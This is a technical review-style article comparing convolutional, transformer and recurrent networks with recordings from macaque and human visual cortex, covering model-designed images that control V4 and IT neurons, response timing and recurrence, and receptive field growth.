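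Before reweighting within layers, some networks were clearly better than others, and in 8 of the 36 pairs the gap was larger than the variation the researchers would expect between people. After reweighting, no gap was that large. Depth made no detectable difference, and neither did accuracy on ImageNet, although error rates ranged from 5% to 21%. With only nine networks, a relation would have had to be strong to be detected. Still, the result is consistent with accuracy mattering a great deal among weak networks, such as the small ones of 2014, and much less among strong ones.

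Many CNN designs can therefore serve as models of IT, at least if reweighting is acceptable. This leaves open whether the model must be a CNN at all. Storrs and colleagues suggest that the structure the nine networks share, a deep feedforward stack of local filters, matters more than their differences. They could not test this because every network in the comparison had that structure.

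## Images designed by a network to control V4 neurons

Almost every comparison so far has scored networks on images experimenters chose in advance, usually photographs or objects pasted onto photographs. On such images, very different networks now score about the same. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite surveys in which hundreds of models predict responses in higher visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of each other.

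Some features tend to appear together in photographs. Faces usually come with hair, for example, so a regression can use model units that respond to hair to predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the outline of a face. The prediction will hold for new photographs too, as long as the faces in them have hair. Photographs also leave much of a neuron's response range untested. In an abstract for Vision Sciences Society's *Model-optimized stimuli* (2025), Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce report that randomly chosen natural images often fail to evoke a neuron's strongest responses, particularly in higher areas.

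Using the model to design images is a stronger test of the model. Researchers compute an image that the model predicts will drive a neuron to a chosen level of activity, then show it to the animal. If the model's prediction depends on hair but the neuron responds to outlines, the image will contain a lot of hair and the neuron will barely respond.

### Driving one site, and driving it alone

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in *Science* in 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded from V4 in three macaques. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024), which reanalysed the recordings, describes the procedure. The monkeys first saw 640 grey images designed like Majaj and Hong's. The researchers then built an encoding model of each V4 site from the internal activity of AlexNet. Each model predicts a response, r(x), to any image x.

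Because every step from pixels to prediction is differentiable, a computer can work out how much r would rise if any given pixel became slightly brighter. These values, one per pixel, form the gradient ∇r(x). Gradient ascent changes the image a little in that direction,

x ← x + η∇r(x)

where η is the step size, and repeats this many times. The network and the fitted weights stay fixed, and only the picture changes. The finished images contained curves and textures but no object that a person could name.

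The researchers tried to drive one site beyond the activity that natural images produce ("stretch" control), and to drive one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet ("one-hot" control). One-hot control is harder because nearby sites often have overlapping receptive fields and similar preferences, so an image can activate one without the others only through small differences between them that the model has captured.

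Stretch images raised activity by about 40% on average compared with natural images, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. For most of the sites tested, one-hot images raised activity at the target with little increase at its neighbours. Both results are impressive for a model fitted only to pictures of objects. However, the 40% figure depends on which natural images the monkeys saw, and a larger set might have included some that activated the sites more strongly.

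Control was far from complete. The images could not activate some sites without also activating their neighbours, and the model was much less accurate on the images designed with it than on natural ones (about 54% compared with nearly 90%). Some drop is expected, because gradient ascent produces images with very high predicted responses, and some of those predictions are too high.

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* presents such experiments as a move from correlation towards causal evidence. The experimenter makes the neuron fire by changing the image rather than by intervening in the brain's circuits. Success therefore shows that the model has captured how responses depend on pixels, but a network with quite different internal steps could do the same.

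### Thirty-eight networks on the synthetic images

Ren and Bashivan asked whether newer networks would have better predicted V4 responses to the synthetic images. They tested 38 convolutional networks. The networks' correlations with V4 responses ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on natural images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones. With ResNet-50, 85% of sites had a correlation above 0.6 on natural images, but only 38% did on synthetic images. Since AlexNet had guided the design of all the synthetic images, the test may have missed weaknesses peculiar to the other networks.

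The natural images were a poor guide to which features mattered. For many sites, ResNet-50's first layer predicted responses to natural images almost as well as its best layer did, but later layers were often substantially better on synthetic images. Refitting the regression to the synthetic images improved predictions for those images, but the new weights failed almost completely on natural images. The network had features that could predict responses to each set, but neither fit found weights that worked for both.

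A network's accuracy on ImageNet was not significantly related to how well it predicted V4 responses to either set of images. The five networks that best predicted responses to the synthetic images had all been trained adversarially. Adversarial training alters the training photographs slightly to make the network misclassify them, and trains the network to give the right label anyway. A network trained this way is called robust. More robustness was not always better, because networks trained with alterations of intermediate size predicted V4 best.

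Researchers can also improve a model by training it on neurons' responses to images it designed, which the 2019 study did not do. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a later project that built a model of V4 by alternating between recording and training. The researchers then compressed the 60-million-parameter model into models 5,000 times smaller, with comparable accuracy. A large network may therefore help researchers find a description of a V4 neuron without being part of that description.

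### From V4 to IT

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of control to IT, using a robust ResNet-50 as the model. They subtly changed ordinary photographs instead of creating abstract patterns. On the first day, they recorded how about ten sites responded to natural images. Overnight, they fitted the model and computed the changes, and the next day they showed the monkeys the original and changed versions of each photograph.

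The changes were nearly invisible, but some had very large effects. One site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. The experimenters also tried to raise activity at several sites together in chosen proportions. In these tests, the intended change in activity was about two and a half times the unintended change.

The model's predictions overestimated how strongly and precisely it could control the neurons. They were better at ranking the goals by difficulty, since the activity patterns predicted to be easier to produce generally were. A model can evidently be good enough to steer IT neurons and still mispredict how much their responses will change.

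### Images evolved from the neurons' own responses

Also in 2019, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues found images that strongly drive IT neurons without using a model of those neurons. Their paper, *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. A computer shows the animal a set of generated pictures and records how strongly the neuron fires to each. A genetic algorithm then keeps the lists that produced the pictures with the strongest responses, recombines them and adds small random changes to produce the next set. The method needs no gradient, which could not be obtained from a living neuron. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later tested the method systematically in *XDream*.

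In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues tested a model, so a neural response that fell short of its prediction counted against it. The same year, Ponce and colleagues evolved images to find what a neuron responds to. A successful image doesn't support any particular account of how the neuron works, but researchers can use it to test any model by checking whether the model predicts a strong response.

The search depends on the generator. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, the one used in this work had learned to reconstruct photographs from activity in a late layer of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. A CNN therefore still influences the method, although the generator can produce a vast range of contours, colours and textures, many reminiscent of objects. Wang and Ponce warn that generators with more realistic output can make neurons seem to prefer more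 complex features than they do.

One way to check for this is to repeat the search with a different generator. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports experiments in V1, V4 and the rear part of IT in which one neuron guided two searches at once, one using the generator DeePSim and the other using BigGAN. The experimenters mixed the two sets of images at random so that changes in the recording or in the monkey's alertness would affect both searches equally.

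### Images on which two models disagree

An image designed from one model can reveal that model's errors, but it may not distinguish the model from competing ones. A controversial stimulus is an image made so that two models predict different responses. If r₁(x) and r₂(x) are their predictions for the same neuron, an algorithm can search for images that maximize r₁(x) − r₂(x) and for images that minimize it. At least one model must be wrong about each image, and both may be.

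Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced the method with models that classify images. For handwritten digits, they made images that one network confidently labelled a 3 and another a 7, then asked people what they saw. Ordinary digits would not have shown which network was closer to people, because people and networks classify nearly all of them correctly. In the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that discriminative networks, which learn only to tell categories apart, could not explain people's answers. Models that also represent how each digit can look did better. He adds that such tests usually show that all current models are wrong, some less than others.

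More recent work on faces shows how much the choice of images matters. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same convolutional architecture but different training. On randomly generated frontal faces, no network was significantly better than another at predicting people's judgments of how different two faces were. On controversial pairs, two networks, one trained to identify synthetic faces and the other to reconstruct them, predicted these judgments less accurately than the other four. None of the six reached the noise ceiling, and the best network was further below it on the controversial pairs than on the random ones.

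Prince and colleagues applied the method to neurons in IT. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one that predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. For five reliable sites in each of two macaques, they used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from an image predicted to suppress the site to one predicted to excite it. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and actual responses averaged 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second, the averages were 0.71 and 0.31.

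The difference was even clearer with controversial images, which one network predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that sites were excited or suppressed as the robust network predicted. Wang interprets this to mean that the two networks share the features that predict responses to photographs, and that the ordinary network's remaining features are more often spurious. The images altered using the ordinary network appeared to emphasise hair and fur, while those altered using the robust network appeared to emphasise the contours of faces.

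The sample was small, and all the sites were in parts of IT that respond mainly to faces. Still, both networks had the same architecture and the same score on photographs, so the large gap in control must come from training. Researchers who compare a CNN with a ViT that was trained differently could easily confuse the effects of training and architecture.

### Tests that include transformers

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of architectures. The experimenters recorded from V3, V4 or the front of IT in five macaques and fitted models based on ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and ViTs, some with adversarial training. They then used each model to alter ten photographs to produce 11 levels of predicted activity. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but the images they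 produced differed greatly.

Only images designed with the robust ResNet and the robust ViT consistently changed neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Good control therefore did not require convolution. But Wang's abstract gives no separate control scores for the two models, so either could have a sizeable advantage.

Two other studies compare architectures on synthesised images but don't measure brain responses to those images. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) fitted 80 networks from 15 families, including ViT, two other designs that use attention, and ConvNeXt, to human fMRI data from V1 and V4. For each family, they made metamers, which are images that look unlike a given photograph but for which the family's models predict nearly the same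 brain response.

The metamers matched their photographs less closely in other families of networks than in the family that had produced them. On the study's scale, 0 means that a model predicts identical responses to the metamer and the photograph, and 1 is the average difference between predicted responses to two unrelated images. The score averaged 0.09 within the family that had produced the metamer and 0.41 in other families. Models fitted to the same brain data therefore make different predictions about which changes to an image would leave the brain's responses unchanged. The study can't show which family's predictions are right, and the number of networks per family ranged from 1 to 15, which may have affected how well metamers transferred between families.

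In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) changed images too slightly for people to notice and measured how much the predictions of models fitted to human fMRI shifted. Models based on ordinary networks were very sensitive to these changes, and those based on robust networks were much less so. Changes designed for one ordinary network often had little effect on another. McNeal and Ratan Murty treat the sensitivity as a flaw, reasoning that a change people cannot see should not alter a brain response much. That assumption is doubtful, because Gaziv and colleagues recorded large changes in the responses of real IT neurons to nearly invisible image changes. The failure to carry over between networks is better evidence of a flaw, because the networks' predictions conflict and cannot all match the brain's responses.

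No study has yet given CNNs and ViTs the same training, including adversarial training, and compared how well the images designed with each control the same V4 neurons.

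## CORnet-S and the timing of IT responses

The networks that researchers have used to design images for V4 and IT neurons, from AlexNet to the ViTs, are all feedforward. Each produces a single set of activity values for an image, however long the image stays in view, but an IT neuron's firing rate changes within tens of milliseconds. Most comparisons between networks and neurons leave out these changes by averaging the firing rate over time.

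The ventral stream has only a few areas, and every forward connection in it runs alongside at least one that is not forward, as Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) point out in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*. Some of these other connections link neurons within an area, and some lead back from later areas to earlier ones. Neuroscientists call both kinds recurrent because they let signals return to neurons that have already responded. By contrast, high-scoring CNNs since AlexNet have grown to as many as several hundred layers, mostly without recurrence. Assigning those layers to V1, V2, V4 and IT is largely arbitrary.

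One defence of feedforward models is that core object recognition seems too fast to leave much time for signals to circulate.

### Images that IT resolves late

Kar (2019) tested this defence by looking for images that primates recognise easily and a feedforward network does not. Two monkeys saw 1,320 images for 100 milliseconds each and chose which of two objects each had shown. Linear classifiers did the same task using AlexNet's features. Kar measured accuracy as d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as errors become rarer. On 266 "challenge" images, the monkeys' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's. On 149 "control" images, their scores were within 0.4 of each other.

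Kar recorded from 424 IT sites during the task and trained separate classifiers on each 10 milliseconds of activity. An image's object solution time is the moment when IT activity first lets a classifier match the monkeys' accuracy on that image. The median was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

Neurons in both V4 and IT began responding equally quickly to the two sets of images, so the delay did not arise earlier in the visual system. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds when Kar matched the sets in brightness, contrast and level of detail. It was about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys merely looked at the images, and older recordings from monkeys that had never learned the task showed a similar delay. The extra processing therefore seems to be automatic.

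AlexNet's features explained 44.3% of the explainable variance in IT between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% after about 150 milliseconds. The recordings were still reliable then, and the scores were corrected for noise. However, Kar calculated the fit at each moment only for images that IT had not resolved before then. The drop cannot be attributed to time alone, because the later scores also come from harder images.

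Deeper CNNs, including ResNet-101, explained about 6 percentage points more of the late responses than eight-layer CNNs did. Kar suggests that the extra layers perform some of the same computations as recurrence. A circuit that applies the same operation three times gives the same result as three stacked layers with identical weights, so a deep feedforward network can reproduce the computation of a shallow recurrent one. The images that the deeper networks still failed on had even later solution times in IT.

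Another experiment tested whether the late activity matters for behaviour. Immediately after each image, the monkeys saw a scrambled picture for half a second, which is thought to interrupt recurrent processing. The scrambled picture reduced performance more on challenge images than on control images when the images were shown for 34 to 100 milliseconds, but there was no measurable difference when they were shown for 267 milliseconds.

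These results make recurrence likely, but Kar did not disturb any recurrent connections. Stages of the ventral stream are roughly 10–15 milliseconds apart, so a 30-millisecond delay allows for at least two more steps. The signals could circulate within IT, pass between IT and earlier areas, or return from areas beyond IT. *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) cites later evidence for signals returning from beyond IT. Macaques did worse on images with late solution times when experimenters inactivated part of their prefrontal cortex.

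### Four areas with repeated processing

In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) built CORnet-S to answer the objection about depth and recurrence. It has four blocks, which they assigned in advance to V1, V2, V4 and IT, followed by a linear classifier. It is still a CNN because every block uses convolution.

The V1 block contains two convolutions and runs once. Each of the other blocks contains four convolutions and a shortcut like those in ResNet. After one of these blocks has processed its input, its output goes back into the same block as a new input, and the original input is discarded. If x is the input to a block and f is the block's operation, then

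h₁ = f(x), h₂ = f(h₁)

and so on. The V2 and IT blocks run twice, and the V4 block runs four times. The convolution weights are the same on every pass, although each pass has its own normalisation, which rescales the activity. No block sends signals back to an earlier one, so CORnet-S has recurrence within areas but no feedback between them.

Kubilius and colleagues give the depth of CORnet-S as 15, counting each layer once. The network applies some layers more than once, so an image passes through at least 30 layers if every repeat counts.

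CORnet-S reached 73.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 57.7% for AlexNet and 82.9% for PNASNet, a leading network of the time. Further training raised its accuracy to 74.4%, but the researchers kept the version with the highest Brain-Score. For this comparison, they added a timing score to Brain-Score's three original measures.

| Network | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Timing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
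| CORnet-S | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.25 | 0.471 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.412 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0 | 0.407 |
| AlexNet | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.366 |

CORnet-S had the highest average of all the networks tested, but its lead came from the timing score, on which feedforward networks received 0 by definition. Without timing, its average would be 0.544, slightly below the 0.549 of DenseNet-169, a much deeper feedforward CNN. Kubilius and colleagues had also tried hundreds of designs and used the benchmark scores to choose how often each block should run, an advantage that the other networks did not have. Still, CORnet-S roughly matched much deeper networks despite having so few distinct layers.

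To calculate the timing score, the researchers correlated CORnet-S's solution times with those Kar had measured in monkeys. The first pass through the IT block represented the period up to 150 milliseconds and the second pass represented the period after it, so the model could do little more than sort images into early and late. The correlation was weak, at 0.25, but well above chance even though the network had never been trained on neural timing.

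Kubilius and colleagues also varied the circuit to see which parts mattered. Repeating each block at least a few times mattered most, even when they left timing out of the score. But a block that runs only once performs fewer operations, so this comparison does not separate the effects of recurrence and depth. Apart from its timing, CORnet-S has an advantage when training images are scarce.

### Solution times for feedforward networks

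Nayebi and colleagues found a way to measure solution times for feedforward networks, which had previously been given a score of zero by definition. They treated depth as time, spreading a network's layers over the period from 70 to 260 milliseconds. The network's solution time for an image then depends on the first layer at which the object is easy enough to identify. For shallow networks, they mixed units from neighbouring layers to create finer time steps.

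They compared these networks with recurrent CNNs, some found by an automated search for circuits that were accurate on ImageNet. Several recurrent networks matched IT's solution times better than ResNet-152, the deepest feedforward network in the comparison. In a control network, each unit's activity faded gradually, but there were no recurrent connections between units. This network did only slightly better than its feedforward counterpart, so a gradual change in activity is not enough to explain the result.

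*Recurrent Connections in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream Mediate a Trade-Off* (2022), the published version of the study, proposes that recurrence lets the cortex recognise objects well with a limited number of neurons. The brain would reuse the same neurons and take slightly longer, instead of adding more layers.

Other results from Nayebi and colleagues make the drop in fit that Kar reported harder to interpret. When they fitted a separate regression for each 10-millisecond bin, explained variance fell between the 130–140 and 200–210 millisecond bins for shallow networks, ResNet-152 and their own recurrent network. They also found that a simple feedforward network predicted one monkey's IT responses about as well as another monkey's IT responses did, both early and late. Some of the late activity may therefore be specific to each animal and have little to do with recognising the object,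 in which case no model trained only on recognition would predict it. Nayebi and colleagues caution that confirming this would take recordings from many more animals.

Shallow feedforward networks matched IT's solution times about as well as good recurrent networks did when researchers fitted a separate linear map from network to IT at each time point. A regression that can change over time may therefore supply dynamics that the network lacks. The solution times calculated directly from network features are better evidence for recurrence than the falling regression scores.

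Recurrence has not clearly improved predictions of human behaviour. Maniquet and colleagues tested 15 networks, including CORnet-S, and 218 people on pictures of objects that were partly hidden, cluttered or scrambled, conditions that earlier work had linked to recurrent processing. Larger networks were more accurate, and their accuracy varied across conditions more like people's did, whether or not the networks were recurrent.

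### Information lost by averaging over time

Even the first 170 milliseconds may not be a single forward sweep. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) recorded local field potentials simultaneously from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques viewing 1,000 photographs. These potentials are slow voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many neurons near an electrode.

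To see when V4 passes information to IT, they predicted IT activity first from IT's recent activity alone and then from the recent activity of both areas. Adding V4 improved the prediction at two times. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds helped predict IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at 80 milliseconds helped predict IT activity at 120 milliseconds. The IT patterns predicted from the first period most resembled those in the early layers of a ResNet, while the patterns from the second were more like those in its later layers. Most studies average responses over a single window that largely covers both periods.

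Anthes and colleagues then tried to identify the category of each photograph from IT activity. A linear classifier given the average activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds was right 24.6% of the time. A small recurrent network given 20 successive measurements was right 42.5% of the time. The same network reached only 25.4% when given the average and 30% when given the measurements in scrambled order, so most of the gain came from their order. No one knows whether later brain areas use this information. If they do, a model can score well on time-averaged responses and still miss much of what IT conveys about an object.

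### Videos with and without appearance

Moving images are a harder test for a network that computes one response per picture. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 IT sites in two monkeys watching 300-millisecond natural video clips. They compared the recordings with the responses of three groups of networks. Static networks processed each frame separately, recurrent networks carried activity from one moment to the next, and video networks were trained on moving images, for instance to recognise actions.

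Static networks predicted the early responses, from about 90 to 180 milliseconds, much better than the late ones, from about 480 to 570 milliseconds. For these clips, networks with simple recurrence did no better than static ones. Networks trained on video predicted the late responses modestly better, although static networks still predicted the early responses of some neurons better. The late period begins some 300 milliseconds after the one in which Kar found the drop for still images, so different processes may be responsible for the two drops.

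Dunnhofer and colleagues then asked whether IT and the networks represent motion independently of what is moving. They trained decoders on IT activity and on network activations to predict the direction of an object's motion in ordinary clips. They tested the decoders on clips that replaced the object and background with random pixels moving in the same way, which removed shape and texture but kept the motion. The IT decoder still worked well on these clips, but the network decoders, including those for the video networks, fell to chance.

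This test is demanding because the decoder was not trained on the altered clips. A network might carry usable information about their motion in a form the decoder had not learned to read. The failure therefore shows that the networks' code for motion depends on appearance in a way that IT's does not, but it does not show that the networks cannot detect the motion. Video networks do reproduce some effects of time. For example, Chuaqui, Dunnhofer and Kar (2026) report in *IT Duration Coding Reflects Stimulus History* that these networks roughly approximate how IT's coding of duration depends on what the monkey saw before.

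### Passive viewing and active recognition

Most public recordings come from animals that are only looking at pictures. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) found that networks predict IT less well when a monkey is trying to recognise objects than when it is passively viewing them, even though the networks are trained on recognition. They recorded from 155 reliable IT sites in one macaque and 109 in another, using the same 1,320 images during passive viewing and during a task in which the monkeys had to tell objects apart.

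Across 38 networks, forward predictivity was modestly but consistently higher during passive viewing than during the task. The gap was much larger from 170 to 200 milliseconds than from 70 to 100. The abstract describes a similar overall advantage for passive viewing in reverse predictivity, where neurons predict model units, but the reported difference was not significant (p = 0.577).

IT responses recorded during the task were better than those recorded during passive viewing at predicting which images the monkeys would get right. Fide and colleagues learned a mapping from passive to active IT responses and applied it to the networks' features. This improved the networks' predictions of behaviour, which suggests that the task adds something useful to IT responses that the networks lack.

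The researchers attribute the late loss to recurrent processing that the task requires. Attention or preparation for a response could also change IT activity late in a trial, perhaps also through recurrent connections. The effect is small enough that passive recordings remain useful for comparing models, as Fide and colleagues conclude. Its small size is also consistent with Kar's finding that the delay for challenge images was almost the same with and without a task. Much of the late processing appears to be automatic, and the task contributes less.

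### Recurrence in CNNs and transformers

Like a feedforward CNN, a standard ViT runs each block only once, so it produces one set of activity values per image. Neither kind of network can account for firing that changes while the image stays the same, unless the researcher treats layers as moments in time or fits a new regression for each moment. Both also receive only the image, so neither can respond differently when the monkey has a task to do. These failures are evidence against both kinds of feedforward model and give no reason to prefer convolution to attention.

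CNNs and ViTs could both be made recurrent. Because a ViT keeps the same number of tokens from block to block, it could apply one block several times with the same weights, much as CORnet-S does with its convolutional blocks. CORnet-S, ResNet and DenseNet all use convolution, so comparing CORnet-S with the other two tests the value of recurrence. The higher timing score of CORnet-S is therefore not evidence that a CNN is a better model than a ViT.

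*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) does find a difference between the two architectures, though in people and with a coarser measure. The study used six CNNs and two ViTs to predict electrical activity recorded from the scalps of ten people. Early and intermediate layers of both predicted this activity about equally well. In deeper layers, the CNNs' predictions became much worse, but the ViTs' did not. The IT block of CORnet-S predicted the activity as poorly as the last layers of the other CNNs, so its recurrence did not prevent the decline.

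The ViTs' advantage depended on using a separate token for each patch, and pooling the tokens weakened their predictions. This may mean that ViTs simply retain more image detail in their deep layers. For every network, the predictable signal was strongest at the back of the head, over the earlier visual areas. A deep ViT layer could predict that signal well by retaining information that V1 and V2 also carry, without being any more similar to IT.

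## Hierarchy, local computation and receptive fields in cortex, convolution and self-attention

The experiments so far judge networks by how well they predict recordings. Another argument for CNNs starts from the anatomy of the cortex.

1. The ventral stream works in stages, with V1, V2, V4 and IT passing signals forward in turn.
2. A neuron draws its forward input from a small region of the stage below.
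3. Receptive fields therefore grow from V1 to IT.
4. CNNs have all these properties by construction. A standard ViT has stages too, but each unit can draw on the whole stage below, so its receptive field has no room to grow after the first block.

On this argument, a CNN is the more plausible model of the ventral stream, at least before any comparison with data. VanRullen and Alamia (2021) defend a moderate version in *GAttANet*, where they treat CNNs as a fair first approximation to the initial forward sweep of activity. Their reason is that a series of convolutions would produce the growth in receptive field size, tolerance and complexity seen between V1 and IT.

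### From simple cells to trained filters

Fukushima's Neocognitron, the forerunner of CNNs, repeated Hubel and Wiesel's circuit of simple and complex cells several times to imitate the whole ventral stream. Lindsay describes its simple cells as arranged in planes, with every cell in a plane applying the same grid of weights at a different position. The cells in a plane therefore have identical preferences, whereas the cells Hubel and Wiesel found at different positions had similar ones.

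The Neocognitron learned its weights from repeated exposure to unlabelled images. HMAX kept the alternation of simple and complex cells, and its complex cells took the largest value among their inputs, as max-pooling still does in many CNNs. Researchers fitted models of this family to the responses of V4 neurons to complex shapes, and found that the models' performance corresponded to the first 100–150 milliseconds of human visual processing. Computer scientists had shown in 1989 that a small CNN could learn to read handwritten digits from labelled examples, and AlexNet later applied this approach to photographs.

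### How a receptive field grows in a CNN

The growth of receptive fields in a CNN follows from two numbers for each layer: the width of its filter, k, and its stride, s, which is the distance the filter moves between neighbouring positions. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) gives the standard formulas

r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) · j_(l−1)

j_l = j_(l−1) · s_l

where r_l is the width in pixels of the receptive field of a unit in layer l, and j_l is the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring units' receptive fields. Both start at 1, for a single pixel.

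| Layer | Filter width k | Stride s | Spacing j after the layer | Receptive field r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 |

All four convolutions have filters of the same size, but the first two each add 2 pixels to the receptive field and the last two each add 4. The pooling layer adds only 1 pixel itself, but it doubles the spacing between units, so each later filter adds twice as many pixels. For a given filter size, the amount a layer adds to the receptive field is therefore proportional to how much earlier layers have shrunk the map.

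These layers are the first five of VGG-16, a widely used CNN from 2014. Continuing the calculation to its last pooling layer gives a receptive field 212 pixels wide. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) wrote software to do this calculation for many networks, and in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* they report the same figure for VGG-16, along with 195 pixels for AlexNet, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. A standard input image is 224 pixels wide, so units in the last layers of these ResNets can depend on all of it. In principle, a deep CNN is therefore as global as a ViT by the end of the network, and the two differ in their early and middle layers.

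### Comparison with receptive fields in the cortex

Comparing these sizes with those in the cortex requires converting pixels to degrees, and the conversion depends on how large the image appears to the animal. The table assumes that a 224-pixel image spans 10°, the limit for core object recognition, so one degree covers about 22 pixels. The sizes in degrees are the typical values from *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information*.

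| Area | Receptive field | Equivalent in pixels | Layers of VGG-16 with fields in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.5–2° | 11–45 | 4th to 7th convolutions |
| V4 | 2–10° | 45–224 | 8th to 13th convolutions |
| IT | 10–30° | 224–672 | None of the convolutions |

VGG-16's layers match the cortical areas in the right order, and its 13 convolutional layers cover the range of receptive field sizes from V1 to V4. The network reaches the size of IT's receptive fields only in its final layers, which combine all positions at once. But if the picture spanned 5°, each area's range of receptive field sizes in pixels would double, and the layers would match different areas. The calculation therefore supports the claim that receptive fields grow in both systems, but it does not establish which layer corresponds to which area.

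Receptive field sizes also vary widely within IT. In *Spatial Sensitivity of Macaque Inferior Temporal Neurons*, Op de Beeck and Vogels found receptive fields from 2.8° to 26° wide in the front part of IT. The smallest would be typical in V4. The growth from V1 to IT is therefore a trend in typical sizes. In a convolutional layer, by contrast, all units have theoretical receptive fields of the same size, except those cut off by the edge of the image.

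Rust and DiCarlo found that IT distinguishes objects better than V4 does across changes in position, size and context, and that larger receptive fields explain only part of this advantage. The rest comes from neurons that keep the same rank order of preferences among objects within their receptive fields. A network could have receptive fields of the right size and still lack this property.

The sizes calculated for CNNs are also upper limits. They count every pixel that could influence a unit, however weakly. In the example above, consider a single row of pixels and the first two convolutions. The centre pixel can reach a unit in the second layer by three routes, its neighbours by two each, and the outermost pixels by one. If all the weights are equal, influence is therefore in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in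 Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that this profile approaches a bell curve as layers accumulate. For n layers with equal weights and a stride of 1, its standard deviation is

σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

With 20 layers of three-pixel filters, the theoretical receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but a band of two standard deviations on each side of the centre covers only about 15 pixels. With 80 layers, the widths are 161 and about 29 pixels. Adding layers widens the region that most influences the output, but that region becomes a smaller share of the theoretical field.

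Luo and colleagues call this region the effective receptive field. They measure it by calculating how much the unit's activity would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Training enlarges it, as does shrinking the feature map, while shortcut connections like those in ResNet make it smaller. An experimenter maps a neuron's receptive field by finding the positions where a stimulus noticeably changes the firing rate, so the result is closer to an effective receptive field than to a theoretical one. A fair comparison would therefore give CNNs smaller fields than those in the table.

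### Local sampling in the cortex

The premise that neurons sample small regions has good support. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017) notes that the visual cortex seems to have no fully connected layers, in which every neuron would receive input from every neuron in the previous stage. Instead, each neuron receives a converging cone of connections from the stage below and sends a diverging cone to the stage above. The fully connected layers at the end of typical early CNNs, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, therefore seem to be a poor match for the visual cortex.

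Brain scans in humans suggest that V2 and V3 sample patches of V1 of about the same size everywhere, much as a convolutional filter has a fixed width. Receptive fields in V2 and V3 get larger with distance from the centre of gaze when measured in degrees. *The relationship between cortical magnification factor and population receptive field size* instead measures them by the extent of V1's surface they sample, and this stays constant. The same is only partly true of the human counterpart of V4.

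However, the size is constant on the cortical surface, not in the image. A CNN devotes the same number of units to every part of an image, whereas in human V1 the amount of cortex per degree of visual field falls about a hundredfold from the centre of gaze to the periphery, according to *Unpacking the V1 map*. That paper considers the idea that V1 consists of many copies of one circuit, each performing the same computation at its own scale. If so, convolution would be a reasonable description of V1 once the image had been stretched to match the cortical map. Standard CNNs skip that step, which matters less for small images near the centre of gaze than for a whole scene.

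### Self-attention

To compute its attention weights, each block of a ViT multiplies every token x_i by three learned matrices, which gives three lists of numbers: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The query and the keys determine how much patch i draws on each patch j,

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

and the output for patch i is the weighted average of the values,

y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

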